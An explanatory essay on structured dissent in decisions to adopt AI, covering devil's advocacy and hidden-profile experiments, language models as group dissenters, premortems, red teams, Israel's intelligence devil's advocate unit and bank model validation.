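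In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) looked at the solutions people produced. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. In every condition that included dissent, an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same scripted objections. Participants who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more solutions and more creative ones. Devil's advocates had no significant effect on the number or quality of solutions, regardless of what participants knew about the advocates' real views.

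These experiments measured what individuals thought or proposed after reading objections on a screen. More ideas about a claims system are not necessarily better ideas, and the experiments did not test whether a group that argued face to face would make a better decision.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. The researchers tested whether groups sought mainly information that supported their favourite. Real disagreement prevented this more effectively than devil's advocacy did, and confidence helped to explain the results. In an AI rollout, a one-sided search might mean reading the vendor's case studies but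 not asking for the pilot's error log.

A firm can also combine sincere dissent with a devil's advocate. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. Groups became less inclined to persist with a losing choice when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. This is encouraging for AI projects that have already cost a lot, because assigning someone to criticize the plan may keep real disagreement from fading as the group settles into it.

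### Hidden profiles

To test whether disagreement improves decisions, researchers need a task with a right answer. They often use a hidden profile, in which each group member knows something the others do not, and the best option becomes clear only when they combine what they know.

An AI committee can easily face a hidden profile. Suppose the IT manager knows that the proposed system misreads scanned forms, but thinks customers rarely send them. The head of claims knows that a third of forms arrive as scans, but doesn't know that the system misreads them. Each thinks the system is fine, although they would have enough information to reject it if they combined what they know.

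Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. They gave each student only six of the ten facts about each candidate, divided so that the best candidate, C, looked worse than the others to anyone working alone.

| Candidate | What one student knew | What the three knew together |
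|---|---|---|
| C | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| A, B and D | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses each | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses each |

The students first studied their facts and chose a candidate privately. The researchers then used these choices to form 135 groups, so the disagreement was sincere, not role-played. For comparison, some groups received all the facts from the start.

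| Group before the discussion | Number of groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, but nobody favoured C | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured C | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement improved decisions even when every member initially favoured a wrong candidate. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. They also talked more about candidate C, and this accounted for their greater success. It made no difference to the decisions whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three favoured different candidates.

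The benefit of mistaken dissent is less certain than that of having someone who favours the right option. The rise from 7% to 26% was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and about three-quarters of the groups with mistaken dissent still chose the wrong pilot. Stasser and Titus (1985), who invented the task, found no benefit from disagreement. Groups they set up to disagree chose correctly 12% of the time, and groups they set up to agree did so 24% of the time. But they tried to create disagreement by giving members different facts, and members' actual preferences matched the plan in at most 15 of 57 groups.

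The groups with all the facts did far better than those that merely disagreed. A firm could therefore ask each department to write down what it knows about the AI system, then send everyone the combined list before the meeting. A real list will be messier than the one in the experiment, since people don't always know which of their facts matter. The students also knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that each of them held unique information, which a committee may not realise.

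An appointed critic can help with hidden profiles too. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues warn that devil's advocacy may help less when the facts everyone shares point more strongly to the wrong option.

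Disagreement can also leave a group with several good points and no way to fit them together. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2021), in *Group-level integrative complexity*, asked groups of four students to write a joint statement on a complex political issue. Groups whose members disagreed acknowledged more points of view. They connected these views better if two members began the discussion, the others joined one at a time, and the group summed up before each arrival. At the insurer, the head of claims might join after IT and operations have summarised their case, and point out what they left out. The experiment had only 12 groups in each condition. Because the issue had no right answer, the researchers judged the statements by how well they related different views to each other.

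### Why both sets of results can be right

Supporters of devil's advocacy compare it with discussion that has no organised criticism. Nemeth's work and the 2002 experiment also compare it with sincere disagreement. Most of the findings are compatible, because an appointed critic can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one.

Devil's advocacy did not outperform having no dissent in Nemeth's research, but it did in Schweiger's experiments. The procedures probably explain some of this difference. In Schweiger's experiments, half of the group wrote a critique, and the planners had to revise their plan until the critics accepted it. Nemeth's participants only had to read one person's scripted comments and did not have to change anything in response. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that the benefits of devil's advocacy may come from the structure it gives to a discussion rather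 than from the dissent.

The researchers also measured different things. A planner can privately think of more reasons to like the claims system and still remove storm claims from it because the critics insist. Nemeth's list of thoughts would record the private reasons, while a rating of the written plan would record the improvement. The insurer's customers would benefit even if the planner were still just as enthusiastic.

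A firm that uses devil's advocacy should require a written reply to each objection. Inviting someone to "play devil's advocate for a minute" is closer to what Nemeth tested. Before appointing anyone, the chair should find out whether a member already disagrees, for example by holding an anonymous ballot. If nobody does, the chair could invite someone from outside the committee who has used the system and dislikes it. Appointing a critic makes most sense when the firm has tried and failed to find a sincere one.

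### An advocate who already agrees with the criticism

Suppose the head of claims thinks the AI system is unreliable, and the chair, unaware of this, asks them to play devil's advocate. The objections will be sincere, but the committee will hear them as part of a role. The head of claims could try to correct this by saying, "I actually believe this."

Nemeth and colleagues included a condition in which the devil's advocate argued for a position that everyone knew the advocate already held. This advocate did no better than the other devil's advocates, and worse than a dissenter who made the same arguments without being asked. Nemeth thinks people see less courage in someone playing a role, and interact with that person differently because there is no point trying to change a role-player's mind.

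On this evidence, the chair should not give the role of devil's advocate to someone who already objects. It would be better to say, "The head of claims disagrees with this plan, and I want us to hear why." The chair could then give the role to someone else or leave it unfilled.

The role may still be useful if it gives a frightened employee permission to speak. Suppose that a sincere objection has a 0.3 chance of changing the decision and the same objection from a devil's advocate has a 0.15 chance. These numbers are invented, since Nemeth measured solutions rather than changed decisions. If the head of claims has a 0.3 chance of speaking up unprompted and a 0.9 chance with the role, the chances of a changed decision are

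0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 without the role and 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 with it.

The role is better here because it triples the chance that the person speaks up but only halves the weight of the objection. For someone who would speak up 80% of the time without the role, the first figure becomes 0.24 and the role does harm.

The kind of objection also matters. The dissenters in Nemeth's experiments offered arguments, which listeners can easily discount if they doubt the speaker's conviction. The committee can check a list of wrongly sorted claims, so it is harder to discount.

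### Disagreement in top management teams

The main evidence against dissent in general comes from *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018), a meta-analysis of 78 articles. It examines strategic dissent, meaning differences among a firm's top managers in their ideas, preferences and beliefs about its strategy. Samba and colleagues found that these differences were associated with worse outcomes for the firm, although many people expect them to improve decisions. Managers who disagreed had poorer relationships and were worse at exchanging, discussing and combining information.

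The last finding is the opposite of the result in the pilot experiment, where groups that disagreed shared more. The students met once, had a clear goal and no reason to protect a budget. Top managers work together for years, and a disagreement about whether the firm should rely on AI can also be a struggle over whose department will shrink. De Dreu and Weingart similarly cite studies in which teams with more conflict were less productive and less satisfied, although some theorists thought a little conflict could help.

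The meta-analysis does not test devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry. In this research, strategic dissent means a difference in what managers believe, whether or not they state their views or anyone organises a discussion. A devil's advocate criticises one plan for a limited time, and then the group decides. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since poor results can make managers disagree about strategy.

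The findings are evidence against filling a management team with people who have different goals in the hope that their arguments will improve its decisions. If an insurer's executives disagree about whether to use AI at all, they may need to settle that before a debate over one claims system can help. If they agree on the aim, such as paying honest claims faster, critics can criticize the system without reopening the whole strategy.

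### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model can also argue against a plan, which spares employees the risk of doing so. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested this with 48 people in South Korea, in 12 groups that each had three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions encouraged the seniors to favour a safe option and the junior to favour a bold one, and the seniors would decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. Each group had to choose whom to promote and which contractor to hire. They made one decision without AI and the other with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

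When the model took part, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Juniors' psychological safety rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but this could easily be due to chance. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment could not test whether people made better decisions.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to 96 people in 24 groups. In half of the groups, the junior could privately send the model an objection, which the model rephrased and posted as its own. The model also posted counterarguments it had generated itself, so that the seniors could not tell which ones came from the junior.

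Juniors who had this private channel participated more in the discussion but felt more marginalised and less psychologically safe, with an average safety score of 3.17, compared with 4.25 for juniors in discussions without AI. Many had expected the model to help them be heard. Juniors whose groups received only the model's own counterarguments scored 4.08. That average and its spread are identical to those in the 2025 paper, so the two papers probably share participants, and the results for AI counterarguments do not count as independent confirmation.

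Across the whole experiment, the groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. The seniors may have been right, but the AI channel did not give the juniors much power over the decision. This gives an insurer reason to be careful about letting a chatbot pass on claims handlers' objections. Executives might dismiss the handlers' evidence as one more automated comment, and the handlers could not defend it without revealing who they were.

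Two larger experiments used hidden profiles. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and Rothschild (2025) had 1,475 people in 281 groups choose a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least active members. But Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* that this facilitator did not reliably help groups choose the right city. They designed one that also played devil's advocate.

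Córdova and colleagues asked 138 groups of three strangers to pick the best of three job candidates in a text chat. A third of the groups worked without AI. In the others, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the conversation and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another option when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. After each message, the model scored how helpful each action would be from 0 to 100, and it stepped in only if the highest score was above 70. The researchers did not tell it which candidate was best. It wrote to everyone in half of the groups with AI, and to each member privately in the other half.

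All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (32.6%) and in 26 of 46 (56.5%) with either version of the AI. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with the AI (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28), so the true benefit could be small or very large. Participants preferred the version that wrote to everyone.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from devil's advocacy, because nearly everyone saw a summary, most saw a devil's advocate message, and the researchers did not test the two separately. The model also made groups much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate, right or wrong. A group that voted two to one for the best candidate counted as a failure, so the model may have helped partly by getting people to agree. The groups also already had sincere disagreement, because the researchers had given each member facts that favoured a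 different candidate. The experiment therefore does not show that a model can replace a human dissenter on a committee where everybody likes the plan.

A model in an AI adoption meeting would have a further handicap, because the people present may not know the relevant facts. Córdova's participants each had a short list of such facts to share, and the model only had to get them talking. If nobody on the insurer's committee has handled a storm claim, nobody will be able to answer a model's question about what happens to those claims.

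## Premortems

A committee with no sincere dissenter can have all its members criticise the plan at once by running a premortem, in which they assume that the plan has failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who devised the exercise with colleagues, argued in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that projects fail partly because people are reluctant to voice doubts during planning. In a premortem the leader has asked for weaknesses, so naming one looks less disloyal.

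### Klein's procedure

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally find impolitic to mention.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and the team keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
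5. After the session, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Because people write before anyone speaks, the first speakers can't set off an information cascade. Klein describes a project to give military planners new software, in which one team member said nothing during a long kickoff meeting. In the premortem, this person pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had a much faster shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it. McDermott (2023), who attended one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate, remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful. In an ordinary meeting, a junior employee may feel more pressure to keep quiet.

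A premortem is a single meeting, whereas a risk register is a list of risks that a firm keeps throughout a project, with a rating and a response for each. A firm can use a premortem to find risks for the register. In EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a guide from a group of US Department of Energy contractors, the whole team writes a response under each cause of failure before the causes go into the register.

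Engineers and hospitals also use failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team goes through a system or process part by part and lists how each part could fail. *An Innovative Model of Stroke Care for Rapid Assessment and Discharge* describes such an analysis for a Canadian stroke programme. In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues point out that this method is hard to use before a team knows what the parts are. Their team of six was designing a device that libraries would lend to people with little computer experience. Two premortems, which took about an hour and a half in all, produced 30 causes of failure and 33 possible solutions, 15 of which nobody on the team had considered before. They warn that a premortem does not guarantee a complete list, so it should not replace more methodical checks where failure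 could be dangerous.

In a worst-case exercise, a team tries to name the most harmful thing that could happen. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommends premortems for AI projects for much the same purpose, but a team that thinks only of disasters may miss less dramatic failures. One cause of failure on Bettin's list was that borrowers would lose enthusiasm and give up on a working device.

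In a premortem, unlike in devil's advocacy, everyone criticises the plan, including its sponsor, so no single critic stands out. Nobody has to defend the plan or answer the criticisms, although the requirement to answer may be much of what makes devil's advocacy work.

### A premortem on a hospital scheduling tool

Suppose a hospital has bought an AI tool for its outpatient clinics. The tool predicts which patients will miss their appointments and books a second patient into the same slot. The vendor says 60% of the patients it flags will not turn up. The hospital plans to launch it in all 12 clinics on 1 March.

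In December, the project manager meets with a doctor, a nurse, a booking clerk, a clinic manager and a data analyst. Someone from another department runs the session because Koller and Lovallo, who write about corporate strategy, advise against having the chief executive or the project's champion run it. The leader begins, "It is 1 September, and we have just switched the tool off. Why did we do that?"

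The clerk writes that clerks have always phoned patients who tend to miss appointments, so many of the patients the tool flags will come. Nobody else in the room knew about the calls. The nurse writes that when both patients arrived, nurses had to decide who would wait. Real tools have caused similar trouble. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes AI tools that shift work from doctors to nurses without anyone acknowledging it. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* notes that a technically sound system may achieve nothing if it is unclear who should act on its output.

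By the end of the week, the list looks like this:

| Cause of failure | Test or change | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder calls brought in the patients the tool had flagged | Let the tool flag 200 patients without double-booking them, and count how many attend | Data analyst | 31 January |
| Nurses had to decide which patient waited | Write a rule for double bookings and try it in one clinic | Clinic manager | 15 February |
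| Staff resisted the tool | "Communicate better" | None | None |
| Text reminders would have solved the problem for less | None | None | None |

The analyst's test can change the launch. Suppose the second patient in a slot turns up 90% of the time. If the vendor is right, 40% of flagged patients attend, and both patients arrive in

0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of double-booked slots.

If the calls bring in 70% of flagged patients, the chance of a clash in each double-booked slot is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. A clinic that double-books five slots in a morning would then have about three clashes instead of two.

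The analyst also needs to know what result would count against the tool. The vendor's figure implies that about 80 of the 200 patients will attend, so the hospital could agree in advance to postpone the launch if more than 100 do. Without such a stop rule, the tool might go live on 1 March even if the analyst reports that 140 attended. The hospital also should not rely on tests it ran before the purchase. A participant in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* described a product that a health care institution had validated before buying, but that produced too many false positives in practice.

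The entry about staff resistance describes an objection as an obstacle and leads to no action, because it leaves out who resisted and why. If someone had to ask the clerks about their objections by 10 January, the hospital might learn about more problems like the one with the reminder calls.

Something similar may have happened when a technology company held a premortem on an advanced-analytics system for an aviation programme. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes the case, which seems to be the closest published one to an AI rollout. The team imagined that the project had failed within six months. The biggest causes it listed included the difficulty of getting resources and approvals quickly, and the need to counter resistance from important stakeholders who would have to learn a new system. McKinsey credits the exercise with a stronger plan and a more resilient team, but gives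 no measured results or examples of changes to the plan. *Bias Busters* also doesn't say whether anyone asked if the resistance was justified.

The entry about text reminders also leads to no action, because it is about whether the hospital should have bought the tool, and the project manager has no authority to cancel the contract.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

Advocates often say that imagining failure makes people 30% better at identifying its causes. The figure comes from Klein, who wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

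Collins's *The premortem* explains that, in the experiment, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers only counted the reasons and did not assess their quality, so the experiment does not support the claim that people identified reasons "correctly".

Suppose a team that asks what might go wrong lists ten causes, four of which are real dangers. A 30% increase would give it 13 causes, but the 1989 result doesn't show how many of the extra three would be real dangers. The team might now know of seven real dangers, 75% more than before, or it might still know of only four and have a longer list to read.

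The claim has changed further as others have repeated it. EFCOG's guide cites unnamed "studies" for an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. A textbook from Saylor Academy credits the gain to imagining what could go wrong, which is closer to what the less productive group in 1989 did. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* turns the 30% into a gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, as if premortems helped people predict what will happen. The Atlantic Council is more careful, saying only that people generally find it easier to think of plausible reasons for an event if they imagine it has already occurred.

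The evidence on the quality of the reasons is better. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compared premortems with brainstorming. In Collins's account, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in random teams of four to six on a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. They had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. Senior faculty members then scored the results blind. A risk counted as good if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

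The premortem teams identified significantly more good risks and recommended more effective changes. They were also better at spotting serious risks that the real torpedo project's team had missed. This supports Klein's general claim that a premortem helps people find causes worth knowing about, but it does not support the 30% figure. The study covered only one case, and the teams did not have to persuade anyone to make their changes.

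### What happens to people's confidence and performance

Most experiments on premortems have measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students in five experimental conditions to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic (*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, 2010). According to Collins, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. The students then suggested solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group.

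Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. Nobody carried out the lockdown plan, so the experiment could not show which students judged it most accurately.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, found a similar fall in confidence among 53 students who judged a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. The students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task (p = 0.024). In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did a premortem alone lost about as much confidence as those who did one in a group, although a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference. If working alone is good enough, a firm could collect written answers from staff who can't leave their posts for a meeting. Gilmartin, Lippman and colleagues, in *How will the Rural Transitions Nurse Program fail?*, used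 a silent, written version to prepare a nursing programme at five US veterans' health facilities.

Experiments at Michigan Technological University measured more than confidence. In the first, 52 Army cadets working in teams planned and carried out six timed field exercises, using a premortem for half and a standard military planning method for the rest. The teams committed fewer fouls and showed less fixation when they used the premortem, and they took no longer to plan or finish. This is the most direct evidence that premortems can change what people do. But the cadets carried out their own plans and could act on any flaw they had noticed, whereas a booking clerk who notices a flaw in an AI tool has to persuade somebody else to act.

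In the second experiment, 72 people used either a premortem or a worst-case exercise to evaluate their group's plan for an engineering task. The number of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly between the methods, but the kinds did. In a third experiment, with 82 people and a more complex, unfamiliar plan, premortems produced more reasons. A premortem may therefore be more useful when a team knows little about what it is adopting, as is often true of AI.

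The largest set of experiments is less favourable. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball playoff results (937 people), predicted how they would do at fantasy football (708), set a health goal (615) or estimated how many of 20 anagrams they would solve (85). Some imagined a bad result and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being steered towards a good or bad one, or were not asked to imagine a result. Everyone then had a chance to improve their result, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

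The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. It did not affect whether they acted to improve their results. Gandhi and colleagues later presented the work in the *Academy of Management Proceedings* (2022).

These were individuals' own forecasts and goals, not plans that a group would carry out. The available action was also small, and members of a project team have colleagues who can object when they blame bad luck. Even so, a team adopting AI can easily blame the vendor. "The vendor's model was poor" may be true, but it gives the hospital nothing to do. "We didn't test the vendor's model on our own patients" describes the same failure and suggests a test. When someone offers the first kind of explanation, the person running the premortem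 can ask for the second.

A firm might also ask a language model to run the premortem. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested a prompt that combined a premortem with an analysis of hypothetical scenarios, and found that it did not significantly improve the models' forecasts (p = 0.48). The result is weak evidence about whether a model could list useful causes of failure, and the models have since improved.

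### When lower confidence changes a decision

A loss of confidence should change a decision only if it makes another option look better. In the earlier example of an insurer deciding whether to buy a claims system, buying at once was the cheapest option as long as the system had more than about a 53% chance of working. If a premortem lowers the board's estimate from 80% to 60%, the board should still buy at once. A smaller drop, from 60% to 50%, would take the estimate below that threshold, so the board should run a pilot first.

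People become more confident after they suggest solutions, which makes this harder. Suppose the insurer's board drops from 60% confidence to 50%, thinks of some fixes and returns to 60%. The renewed confidence is justified only if the firm carries out the fixes and they work. Otherwise, the board has persuaded itself to buy at once even though the system is no better than before. The firm should therefore wait until the tests are finished before asking people for their final estimates.

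Real teams may also avoid the changes that their own premortems point to. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held premortems early in a year-long project. On average, a team listed 17.8 causes of failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels for example, yet few teams scaled back their designs. The study had no comparison group, so the premortems may have prompted a few cuts. Still, teams seem more willing to add a fix than to give something up. The equivalent in an AI rollout would be a firm that adds training and a help line when it should have launched in two departments instead of twelve.

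A long risk register is weak evidence too. EFCOG's guide reports on 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, which identified 1,232 risks in sessions of about three hours. Of the 425 risks that reached project registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems. But the premortems took place first, so the later reviews could add only risks that the premortems had missed. EFCOG counted the risks and recorded how serious the teams thought they were, but these data do not show how many of the risks occurred or how many projects changed because of them.

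Koller and Lovallo see a premortem as a way to reduce a project's risks after the decision to proceed, and they do not expect it to change that decision. They think this helps people talk, because nobody seems to be attacking the project. Klein's examples fit this description, since both projects were redesigned rather than stopped. The military planners got faster software, and a research team in another organisation revised its schedule after an executive pointed out an approaching corporate review.

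A firm that wants to reconsider the adoption itself has to hold the premortem before it signs the contract. The sponsor may then be more defensive and junior staff more cautious, because the project could still be cancelled. But a premortem before signing would have let the hospital's clerk mention the reminder calls while the hospital was still free to try text messages first.

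## Red teams and independent reviewers with authority to stop a project

In a premortem, the people who will carry out a plan look for its faults, but they often lack the authority to cancel it. A firm can also ask people outside the project to look for faults. Some of these reviewers only advise, such as a red team, which attacks an organisation's plan or assumptions and reports to whoever decides. Others, such as the specialists who test a bank's models, may be able to require changes or delay a launch.

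### Attacking the plan and attacking the model

Red teams began in the military. *פרקליט השטן* ("Devil's Advocate"), an article from the Israeli military journal *Maarachot*, traces them to the Cold War, when "red" stood for the Soviet side. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, describe the basic method, in which analysts play an adversary and adopt its point of view. They also describe "What If?" analysis, in which analysts imagine a surprise and work backwards to the signs that would have preceded it. This resembles a premortem but produces warning signs to watch for as well as causes.

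Suppose a bank wants an AI chatbot to answer customers' questions. A red team could start by testing the assumptions in the business case, which counts every chat that ends without a transfer to a human as a solved problem. The team could phone 50 of those customers and ask whether the bot solved it. One team member could also argue as a customer whose card was stolen abroad at two in the morning, and another as a competitor that advertises human staff. Finally, the team could look for other explanations for the pilot's results and alternatives to the bot. Calls to the bank fell during the pilot, but that might be because it ran in a quiet month. Many calls are about one confusing fee, which the bank could explain better on its statements at almost no cost.

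In AI, "red teaming" more often means attacking a model with hostile inputs. Testers might try to make the bot reveal another customer's balance or promise a refund that the bank doesn't offer. A bank needs this testing too, but the testers take the decision to adopt the bot as given. They could try 5,000 attacks, and engineers could fix every weakness they found, without anyone asking whether clearer statements would have been a better use of the money. When a sponsor tells the board that a red team has approved the bot, the directors should ask whether the team challenged the plan to use the bot or only tested the bot itself.

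### A permanent critic without authority

Israel's military intelligence directorate has a permanent devil's advocate unit that challenges the directorate's own assessments. A commission of inquiry recommended the unit after Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973.

The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* recounts the unit's warnings before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. In September, most Israeli leaders believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted to keep things quiet. The head of the unit argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was changing, especially as Israel and Saudi Arabia moved towards normal relations. The officer says that two notes making this argument, dated 21 and 26 September, went to all the decision makers in the army and the government. The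 officer also presented it at an annual strategy session on 26 September and to the head of military intelligence the next day.

Someone saw a danger and warned people with authority, but the decision did not change. One possible reason is that the unit had lost much of its standing. According to Hanauer and Connell, it had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, adds that the army had lowered the rank of the unit's commander and that the unit had lost its relevance by the time of the attack.

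Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger unit would have persuaded anyone. Military leaders also dismissed warnings from people who had seen the evidence themselves. Sentries reported Gazans examining the border fence with maps, and a senior commander threatened one sentry with a court-martial for continuing to talk about "nonsense". No senior leader is known to have asked for an alternative analysis until the early hours of 7 October.

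The officer's story has weaknesses as evidence. It comes from a letter written in December 2023, when the officer had good reason to stress the warnings. The warnings also seem to have been fairly general. Military intelligence sources cited by The Jerusalem Post said the main failure was Israel's as a whole, because the army, the security service and the politicians had not considered a mass invasion. Leaders who believed the officer might therefore have prepared only for a smaller attack, though even that could have helped. A battalion commander quoted by Hanauer and Connell said one hour's warning would have been enough to get the fighters equipped and in position.

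People also discuss this case because it ended in disaster. To judge the unit fairly, one would need to know how often it warned of attacks that never came. Take some invented numbers. The chance of an attack in any month is 1%, and the unit warns before 80% of attacks but also in 20% of quiet months. The chance of an attack after a warning is then

(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4%.

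The danger has quadrupled to 4%, but a general who ignores the warning will still be right 96% of the time. A 4% risk may not justify calling up the reserves, but it could well justify two weeks of higher alert. A permanent critic might therefore be most useful with the authority to trigger a modest precaution. At the bank, the red team could have the right to demand a two-week test of the bot. In the earlier example, testing flagged projects also did better than vetoing them.

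The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* recommends training all analysts to question assumptions instead of relying on lone contrarians. Hanauer and Connell cite a RAND study in which intelligence reports that used techniques for doing so considered a wider range of outcomes. That finding doesn't show that the reports were more accurate, and better-trained analysts would still have had to convince the same generals.

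### The three conditions of effective challenge

US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. According to the Federal Reserve, these experts need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made.

A hypothetical bank model that predicts which loan applicants will default shows what goes wrong without each of these. Its developers trained it only on people to whom the bank had lent money, so it has learned nothing about the kinds of applicants the bank used to reject. A reviewer without expertise checks that the paperwork is complete and misses the gap. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date may notice the gap but list it as a minor issue. A reviewer without standing reports it as a serious flaw, and the head of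 lending launches the model anyway. The Israeli unit lacked standing in much the same way, as did the auditors in Keil's interviews whose managers ignored their reports.

It can be hard to find one person who meets all three conditions. The developers usually know the model best, but they are not independent. An outside consultant is more independent but may have little influence, while an influential senior executive may be an ally of the sponsor. A bank can combine people, for example by having a consultant test the model and a chief risk officer decide what must change. Regulators care more about the rigour of a validation than about where the validators work in the organisation, so moving them to a separate department does not make their challenge effective.

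The bank assigns validators to review the model, but they are free to approve it, unlike a devil's advocate, who has to oppose the plan. Colleagues therefore have less reason to dismiss a validator's objection as part of the role. That kind of dismissal seems to have weakened the assigned critics in Nemeth's experiments.

### How a bank validates a model

Validation has three main parts, the first of which is a review of the model's conceptual soundness. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and the developers' tests. At this stage an expert should notice that the loan model's data leave out rejected applicants. If the model is too complex to check in theory, validators can compare its results with another model's or use methods that show which inputs drive its predictions.

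Next comes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose it predicted that 3% of 10,000 borrowers would default, which is 300 people, and 420 did. If defaults were independent of each other, the standard deviation would be

√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17,

so a gap of 120 is far too large to put down to chance. A recession can make many people default at once, however, so the validators would also have to check whether the economy had worsened. With only 100 borrowers, five defaults instead of three would mean very little.

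A model can also predict the correct total but be wrong about the groups within it. For example, it might correctly predict 300 defaults but assign 200 to salaried employees and 100 to the self-employed, when the actual numbers were 100 and 200. The bank would then be charging salaried borrowers too much and lending too freely to the self-employed. Validators find such errors only if they compare predictions with results for each group.

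The last part is ongoing monitoring, because a model that worked at launch can fail when the bank's customers, its products or the market change. If the bank starts lending through car dealers, for example, it may attract applicants unlike those in the model's data. The Federal Reserve considers it good practice to do extra analysis before using a model for a new purpose. When a model's performance gets worse, the bank can adjust its output by hand, recalibrate it or rebuild it.

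A bank that buys its model has the same validation work to do, but with less information. Regulators suggest that the bank learn about the vendor's design, development data and results, and keep checking whether the model is accurate and suits its purpose. Internal auditors check whether the validators' work is rigorous, and generally don't repeat it.

### What changed in April 2026

From 2011, US banks followed the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, SR 11-7. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, links the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied, without enough independent challenge, on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress.

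On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew its examiner handbook on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

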